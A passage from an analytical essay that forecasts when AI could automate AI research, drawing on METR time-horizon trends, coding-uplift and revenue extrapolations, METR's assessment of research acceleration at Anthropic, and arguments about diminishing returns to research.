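| One month of work (167 hours), 50% success | January 2027 | Spring 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours), 50% success | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Three years (6,000 hours), 50% success | April 2028 | January 2029 | March 2031 |
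| One year (2,000 hours), 80% success | May 2028 | March 2029 | June 2031 |

Forecasters sometimes revise their targets. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The change amounts to 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he uses. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, acknowledges that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

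The choice of success rate matters about as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The difference is 3.4 doublings, or more than a year of progress if each doubling takes four months. The gap is smaller for Mythos Preview, whose horizon is 16 hours at 50% and about four hours at 80%. The last row of the table starts from the four-hour horizon.

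The critic Gary Marcus objects, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR's curve gives a rough idea of what such data might look like. Mythos Preview's two horizons imply that b is 1, so its success rate would reach 95% (odds of 19 to 1) on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% (99 to 1) on tasks of about ten minutes. A real measurement could differ a good deal, because the fit is a weak guide to such high success rates. The reliability that automation needs depends on how easy it is to check the work. A system that succeeds half the time can try again if a quick test exposes every failure, but even 80% may be far too low if a mistake surfaces only after a month-long training run.

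The line may also bend upwards. A person who can complete a one-year project has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, so later doublings may come more easily than earlier ones. An AI that matched people on projects of every length would have an infinite horizon. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. That moves the date from mid-2028 to the end of 2027, and the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029. The AI Futures forecasters say that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will bend, and that the resulting predictions can differ vastly.

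### Measurements above 16 hours

The starting point of 16 hours is uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used. METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and the newest models failed few of the tasks in the suite. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

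Errors in the human times matter less if they stay constant. METR's testers were skilled professionals, but METR (2026) notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would work faster. METR also left failed human attempts out of its time estimates, and including them would have made the estimates for some tasks longer. If every horizon were ten times too long, the date would be 3.3 doublings later, or 13 months at four months per doubling, but the slope of the line would not change.

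In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates. On the new suite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal. This allows a rough test of the doubling times. If the leading model's horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubled every 89 days, it would have reached about 67 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. Doubling every four months would have brought it to 45 hours, and every seven months to 29. A 40-hour working week is closest to the four-month figure, but METR changed its suite in between and the 16 hours was only a lower bound.

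### Coding uplift and revenue

Because time horizons have these problems, the AI Futures forecasters tried two other measures in August 2026. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the gain, uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a gain (uplift minus 1) that doubles every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the trend reaches the Automated Coder in May 2028.

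The target matters less here than it does with time horizons. In the median case of the group's full simulation, the uplift is 32 when the Automated Coder arrives, and using 32 instead of 20 as the target delays the date by less than four months. The starting value matters much more. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, and an uplift of 4 in August would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04 would push it back to spring 2030.

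The growth rate is just as hard to establish. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was better than Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who think growth is slower. If he had used three and a half months, his date would be November 2027.

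Revenue is the other new measure. Customers pay for messy work that no benchmark contains, so their spending is evidence that AI is useful outside a test. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue (the last month's revenue times twelve) had grown tenfold a year into the range of $10 billion. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how fast customers adopt a product, and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate that coding has been automated. If revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, setting that threshold at $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion moves the forecast back by only a year. Such growth cannot last much beyond $10 trillion, because the world economy is only about ten times larger than that.

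The forecasters got similar dates for the Automated Coder from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and found the agreement somewhat encouraging. It is weak evidence for those dates, though, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. Their overall medians differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

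### The extrapolations of November 2026

After METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated four simpler trends to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. None of these extrapolations accounts for AI speeding up research further, so each date is too late if the feedback loop is already accelerating.

| Trend | Date of SAR | Main assumption |
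|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Taste keeps improving at the recent rate |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and uplift keeps growing exponentially |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Tasks keep moving to higher levels as they have recently |
| Software research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each ECI point multiplies uplift by more than the last one did |

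For research taste, the forecasters estimate how AI's judgement about research compares with that of human researchers, then assume it improves linearly at the recent rate. They give two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in the inputs and one that doesn't. The date is sensitive to how good AI's taste is now. In the runs of the group's simulation that match METR's finding, AI typically already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is one reason those runs have a median date of February 2027.

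Evidence from OpenAI suggests that AI's taste may be worse than that. The researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with every central idea, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Others said agents still lack research taste. The change between the two models is in the direction the extrapolation requires, but a handful of interviews cannot show how fast AI's taste is improving.

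The labour-uplift method works like the August model for coding but covers research work more widely. Lifland and colleagues think exponential growth may be too cautious an assumption, and that employees may overrate how much AI helps them. The first error would make the estimated date too late, and the second would make it too early.

Anthropic's automation index uses the company's own models to rate how much of each research and development task its model Claude does. In September 2026, the company reported that the share of tasks Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Extrapolations from this rise depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If the odds that Claude leads a task keep multiplying by the same factor every six months,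 the share passes 90% in February 2027. Lifland and colleagues' date of late 2027 falls between these. Even a share of 100% would not establish a SAR, because humans would still supervise the work and the company might still rely on its staff to choose the research direction.

The last method combines uplift with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lifland and colleagues infer that each ECI point has recently multiplied software research uplift by a larger factor than the point before, and they extrapolate the growth of this factor in a straight line. If employees' reports of past uplift are accurate, the projected date for SAR is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the date moves to July 2027.

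The four dates span about a year, but most of the methods depend on one company's account of how fast it is changing, or on METR's estimate for that company.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* sets out further differences from ordinary work that METR itself acknowledges: the tasks require no coordination with other agents, few require using a scarce resource well, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Lee points out that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, and people can disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good.

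Naam compared AI horizons on benchmarks with those on real research work at two companies. From the companies' own records, he derives a horizon at 80% success of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. He estimated the benchmark horizons using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. They are roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as the figure from its records, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by more than a hundredfold.

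Part of the gap comes from differences in how quickly people complete the tasks. A specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might count as more than two hours on METR's scale. If the full factor of ten applies, a three- to fourfold gap remains to be explained by messiness and other factors.

A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which at face value delays the dates calculated from METR's horizon by 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or by almost three years if it doubles every seven. But the delay applies only if the forecaster set the target in hours of real research. A forecaster who chose a year-long horizon on METR's tasks, knowing that they are easier than real work, has already allowed for at least part of the gap. Naam credits *AI 2027* with expecting a gap of this kind.

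His more serious claim is that the gap is growing, which would change the slope of the line as well as its starting point. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. From March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's type of curve, drawn through these rates, gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on the benchmark. At 80% success, however, the same curves give a horizon that hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 or 17 in October.

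Naam's slow trend and the benchmark's fast one can therefore both be right. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks while still failing about one in five quite short ones. The calculation is crude because two ranges of task length are too few to confirm the shape of the curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside those ranges. OpenAI also warns that some of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents, rather than from better models.

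Task length also leaves out much of what makes research difficult. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. Tasks can also count as successes even when people helped. In OpenAI's earlier data, which ended in July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

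Naam's criticism applies most directly to forecasts that depend on time horizons. It is less of a problem for the November extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues, who used staff reports, automation levels and the pace of progress instead.

### Work that a computer cannot score

METR has also tested models on work closer to real research. In its NanoGPT speedrun experiment, it compared AI agents with volunteers who compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and METR's study, 82 improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each further 1% speedup.

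Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record and tried to improve it, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. METR calculated the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement, which ranged from nothing to $3,300 depending on the model. Above that budget, a human would achieve more for the same money. METR calls the estimate of human costs very uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

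The November update includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to assess. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now do "borderline above the bar" work on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar is set below real usefulness. The change in ratings does suggest improvement, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Without a reliable trend, forecasters can't extrapolate this work to a date, although designing a good test is much closer to a researcher's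 job than fixing a program with a known fault.

### How far extrapolation can stretch the dates

Two forecasters who accept that the trend will continue can still reach dates eight years apart solely because they choose different thresholds and assumptions. One who requires a month-long horizon at 50% success and assumes a doubling every 89 days gets January 2027. Another who requires a three-year horizon at 80% success, assumes a doubling every seven months and adds Naam's 33-fold gap gets 2035.

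None of these settings gives a date near 2050. For AI to first reach a 2,000-hour horizon in that year, each doubling would have to take almost three and a half years, nearly six times as long as at the slowest of the three rates in the example. A forecaster who expects automated AI research around mid-century must therefore expect METR's trend to break, or believe that people would still have to do essential parts of research even if AI had a very long horizon on tasks of this kind.

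## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones, so researchers can check the second premise (that AI's help speeds up AI progress) against present data. Published figures for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 range from 1.1x to 12x, mainly because some describe labour uplift (how many times more productive AI makes a researcher or engineer) and others describe the pace of progress (how fast AI capability is improving compared with an earlier period). Even a large labour uplift tends to raise the pace only modestly.

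### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher's project takes 100 hours: 40 writing code, 30 choosing experiments and interpreting results, and 30 waiting for the experiments to run. An AI tool then lets her write code ten times as fast but helps with nothing else. Coding now takes 4 hours and the whole project takes 64. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 60 hours.

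AI progress as a whole speeds up even less, because it also depends on larger training runs. If 70% of progress comes from research like hers and 30% from growth in training compute, which the tool does not affect, the overall pace is 0.7 × 1.56 + 0.3, or about 1.4 times what it was.

| What speeds up | Before and after | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 hours to 4 | 10 |
| All of the researcher's own work | 70 hours to 34 | 2.1 |
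| The project, including the wait for experiments | 100 hours to 64 | 1.6 |
| AI progress overall | – | 1.4 |

An engineer who answers "ten times" and a forecaster who answers "1.4 times" could therefore both be right about the same company. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

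The example assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. In practice, they change what they do when one part of the job becomes quick, which makes it harder to infer labour uplift from their output.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked how much more research this implies. He assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that AI gives no help with anything else. In the simplest version of his model,

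research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8 times.

This version fixes how easily code can stand in for other research work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Nobody knows the true value for AI research, but the answer hardly depends on it. Kwa's general model gives these results when code output rises eightfold:

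| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (the simple version) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers move their time to that other work, so code output could rise eightfold only with an enormous speed-up per hour of coding. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend most of their day on it. The two effects nearly cancel. If code could not substitute for other work at all, code output could at most double, because researchers would have to spend the time they saved on everything else. The observed eightfold rise rules that out, provided the extra code is useful.

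That proviso is the weak point. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with the rough central estimate of 1.8 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4 times, for which the simple model gives an uplift of 2.1. Researchers also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and AI may help less with high-stakes code than with routine scripts. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks the amount of useful code may have risen only about 2.5 times, which would give an uplift of 1.6.

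Kwa replies that longer code cannot explain most of the recent rise. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The reply is weaker against Rush's other point, since people are more tempted to write things of little value when code is easier to produce.

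Kwa converts labour uplift into research speed with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who suggests raising the uplift to the power 0.55 when computing power stays fixed. An uplift of 2.5 then makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5. In July, Kwa thought Anthropic might reach an uplift of 3.5 within about a year. His estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's April statement, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of progress.

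### Why self-reports run so high

Anthropic's employees give much larger figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI, according to gentic.news. In October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times the level without AI, on average. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

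METR collected the October figure and gave it very little weight. Staff had voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, without much thought, and were judging their own work rather than the company's progress. By Greenblatt's formula, a true labour uplift of 12 would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is faster than anything in Anthropic's benchmark results.

METR also has reason for caution from a randomised trial it ran in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer; METR, 2026).

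The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Its raw results show some evidence of a speed-up, but many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The researchers believe that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they cannot say by how much.

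Developers in the first trial got even the direction of the effect wrong, but they overestimated their speed by a factor of only about 1.5, far less than five. Correcting for the same error at Anthropic would reduce an uplift of 12 only to about 8. The rest of the gap between 12 and a doubled pace must come from other sources, such as work that AI does not speed up, experiments that wait for computing power, or extra output of little value. Kwa adds that the developers in the trial had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff.

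Formal surveys have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

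### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the pace of progress more directly. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its key employees. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

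Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, and figures for training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys, forecasts for a future model and documents about research that AI had done on its own. Two of Anthropic's leading specialists on the subject met with METR frequently. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

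The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025.

The true uncertainty is wider than this interval. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies across benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

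METR also made a broader judgement, drawing on non-public evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### One jump or a lasting change

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models, so the benchmark results could also reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. A single jump would bring every later milestone in a forecast forward by the same number of months, while a lasting increase in speed would bring distant milestones forward by more than near ones.

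The data from released models alone are consistent with a single jump rather than a lasting change, as Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges, although he was always sceptical of that reading. METR had three more data points from unreleased Anthropic models, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October, and these make a lasting change more plausible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says they also explain why METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

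The two explanations can both be partly right. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by faster growth. This curve fits the data quite well, with a slope after the jump 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster growth begins ten weeks later. Both figures are smaller than METR's 1.9 because the jump accounts for part of the gain. These are one forum user's fits to a handful of points with large error bars, so they show how much the estimate depends on the chosen curve more than they establish a better estimate.

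### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR confidently ruled out one of them, an increase in the growth rate of Anthropic's training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 but stressed that this estimate was subjective and had substantial uncertainty. METR had no decisive evidence on the question, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

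If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Using the 80% as an exponent instead gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. With the benchmark estimate of 1.9 in place of 2, the two methods give 1.72 and 1.67. All four results are close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures forecasters use. The figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card is also 1.7, but it is for the whole acceleration, before METR added the newest models.

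The result depends on both the overall acceleration and AI's share of it. By the first method, if progress doubled in speed and AI caused half of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast. If the overall acceleration were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers already used some AI during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so a factor of 1.7 relative to that period is slightly less than AI's full effect compared with no AI.

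AI's share may be smaller than 80%. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. In a statement quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic says that its staff made the advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from AI models, which were much weaker at the time. Anthropic says it interviewed the people involved but could not publish the details.

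Help from Mythos Preview also cannot explain an acceleration that was already visible when that model appeared, because researchers need time to learn how to use a better model, and the next model then takes months to train before their gains show up in a benchmark score. This is consistent with METR's account, in which other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and AI became the main cause later.

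The best public evidence for a large share is how the work has changed. Another researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding up a single idea took one or two days, and that with AI's help they now test far more ideas. Kwa's estimate also supports a large share. By Greenblatt's formula, research 1.7 times as fast requires a labour uplift of about 2.6, close to the 2.5 that Kwa had inferred from code output in the spring. This supports it only roughly, because the two estimates refer to different months and the formula is uncertain.

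### Redacted evidence and easily graded tasks

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions but could not show the redacted material. It acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

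The redactions are a reason to give the headline figure less weight, but not to think it too high or too low. METR kept control of its conclusions and accepts no payment for its evaluations, and McCandlish says many of the conclusions match his own. His agreement is weak confirmation, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may welcome news of rapid progress. The redacted evidence could still include a non-AI cause that outsiders would weigh differently. For example, one interviewed researcher's preferred explanation appears in the public version only as a redacted non-AI factor.

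Another objection is that the AECI mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. AI developers can train on such tasks and may fit their models too closely to the benchmarks. The gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google may exist at Anthropic too. METR concedes that it does not know how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly specified work. One reply is that much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, such as making a training run more efficient. This reply applies better to running experiments than to choosing which ones to run.

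The earlier growth rate may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look fast by comparison. METR reports reasons to think that Anthropic improved slowly from 2023 to 2025. If the normal rate had been 20 points a year, for example, the recent rate of 29 would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.45.

METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the change. Some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical usefulness. More automation of research could also speed up progress beyond the October rate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to include all of these corrections if each is moderate. Because of the redactions, outsiders have little basis for narrowing it.

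### Anthropic's changing estimates

Anthropic's own estimates rose over the year. In April it put the speedup from AI well below a factor of 2. Its August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, described research as significantly faster because of AI but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), the company lowered its confidence in that assessment because models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to register further improvement.

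In the private version of the August report, the central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" therefore described the estimate accurately, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to an Associated Press article carried by KSL.

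The understatement mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how far AI may speed up research before the company has to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had by then crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

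One result in the August report already suggested faster progress. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outsiders could not have seen this improvement from the models on sale.

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. Mowshowitz cites this figure to argue that METR's finding should have surprised nobody, but it surprised many forecasters. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

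In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish writes that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

A doubled pace is a large change, but it does not show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses a new paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

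A strong first step does not guarantee the second. Suppose a company needs 12 months to gain 30 points on a capability index, and the better AI that results makes its research 1.5 times as fast. Suppose every further 30 points multiplies the speed of research by 1.5 again. What happens next depends on how much harder each gain is than the one before:

| Research needed for each further 30 points | Time for the first four gains | Result |
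|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months | Progress accelerates |
| 1.5 times as much each time | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months | Progress stays steady |
| Twice as much each time | 12, 16, 21 and 28 months | Progress slows down |

In all three cases, AI has made the company's research 1.5 times as fast after the first gain. Forecasters therefore cannot tell from a single measurement whether the speed-up will sustain itself. They need either repeated measurements, to see whether the pace keeps rising, or an independent estimate of how quickly research gets harder.

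The existing measurements are too noisy to show a continuing rise in the pace of progress. According to dprkay's current hypothesis, progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. If so, the pace was still rising in the autumn. But dprkay also says the apparent pattern may just be noise that happens to match what people expected to see.

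Revenue is a check independent of Anthropic's benchmarks, but it is equally inconclusive. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. The combined rate rose because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total, while OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold. The companies' individual growth rates had not risen in the same way. Todd expects a real acceleration for the industry only if Anthropic sustains close to tenfold growth once it makes up most of the market.

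METR found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would be a significant bottleneck to the acceleration at Anthropic over the next twelve months. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. A twelve-month outlook matters for forecasts that place automated AI research in 2027, but it provides little support for claims about a feedback loop that has to run for several years.

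Part of the present gain comes from using more AI, and cost could limit how much further use can grow. Spending on AI by OpenAI's heaviest users appears to have doubled from 10 July to 15 August, according to dprkay's reading of a chart from the company. A researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth a day. Over 250 working days, that would be almost $1.9 million at list prices, or about $190,000 if the true cost is a tenth of that. Even at the lower cost, only a few more doublings would be affordable. Further gains would then have to come from better or cheaper models.

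People still make most of the important decisions. As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals.

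The gap may be narrowing. Anthropic compared its best model's choice of the next step in research sessions with the human's choice, and the model's was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. But choosing the next step within a session is easier than deciding which project deserves six months of work. As long as people make the larger decisions, their time remains one of the slow steps that keep a twelvefold gain in desk work from speeding up research progress as much.

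## Why early advances come cheaply and later ones cost more

Faster research will lead to an intelligence explosion only if each better AI adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires (the third premise). Nobody in the debate denies that AI research gets harder as it advances, but forecasters disagree about how quickly. The disagreement is large enough that some expect an explosion soon after full automation and others expect none.

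### Improvements that nobody can make twice

Language models learn from text collected from the web, where the same licence agreement or product description may appear thousands of times. Training on every copy wastes computation, and the model tends to memorise the repeated passages. A simple program can delete exact duplicates and save a lot of computation, but a developer can make that saving only once. The next step, removing passages that repeat the same content in different words, is harder and saves less. After that, the developer has to work out which of the remaining text is worth training on, and testing each answer means training more models.

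The balance between a model's size and its training data is a similar case. With a given amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Until 2022, most developers made their models too large. That year, researchers at DeepMind used about the same computing power as for the company's previous model to train one a quarter the size on more than four times as much text, and the smaller model performed better. Other developers could copy the new ratio at once. Further adjustments now bring little improvement, because a nearly right ratio wastes almost no computing power.

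Researchers in most fields also have to learn more than their predecessors did before they can add anything new. The forum post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* lists the usual signs, which include larger teams, narrower specialists and longer lists of citations, and cites a literature review that found fairly strong evidence for them. This may slow AI less than it slows people, because a company can train a model on the research literature once and then run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas every human researcher has to study for years. But this ability to copy gives AI no advantage when the problem is that the easy improvements have run out.

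### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

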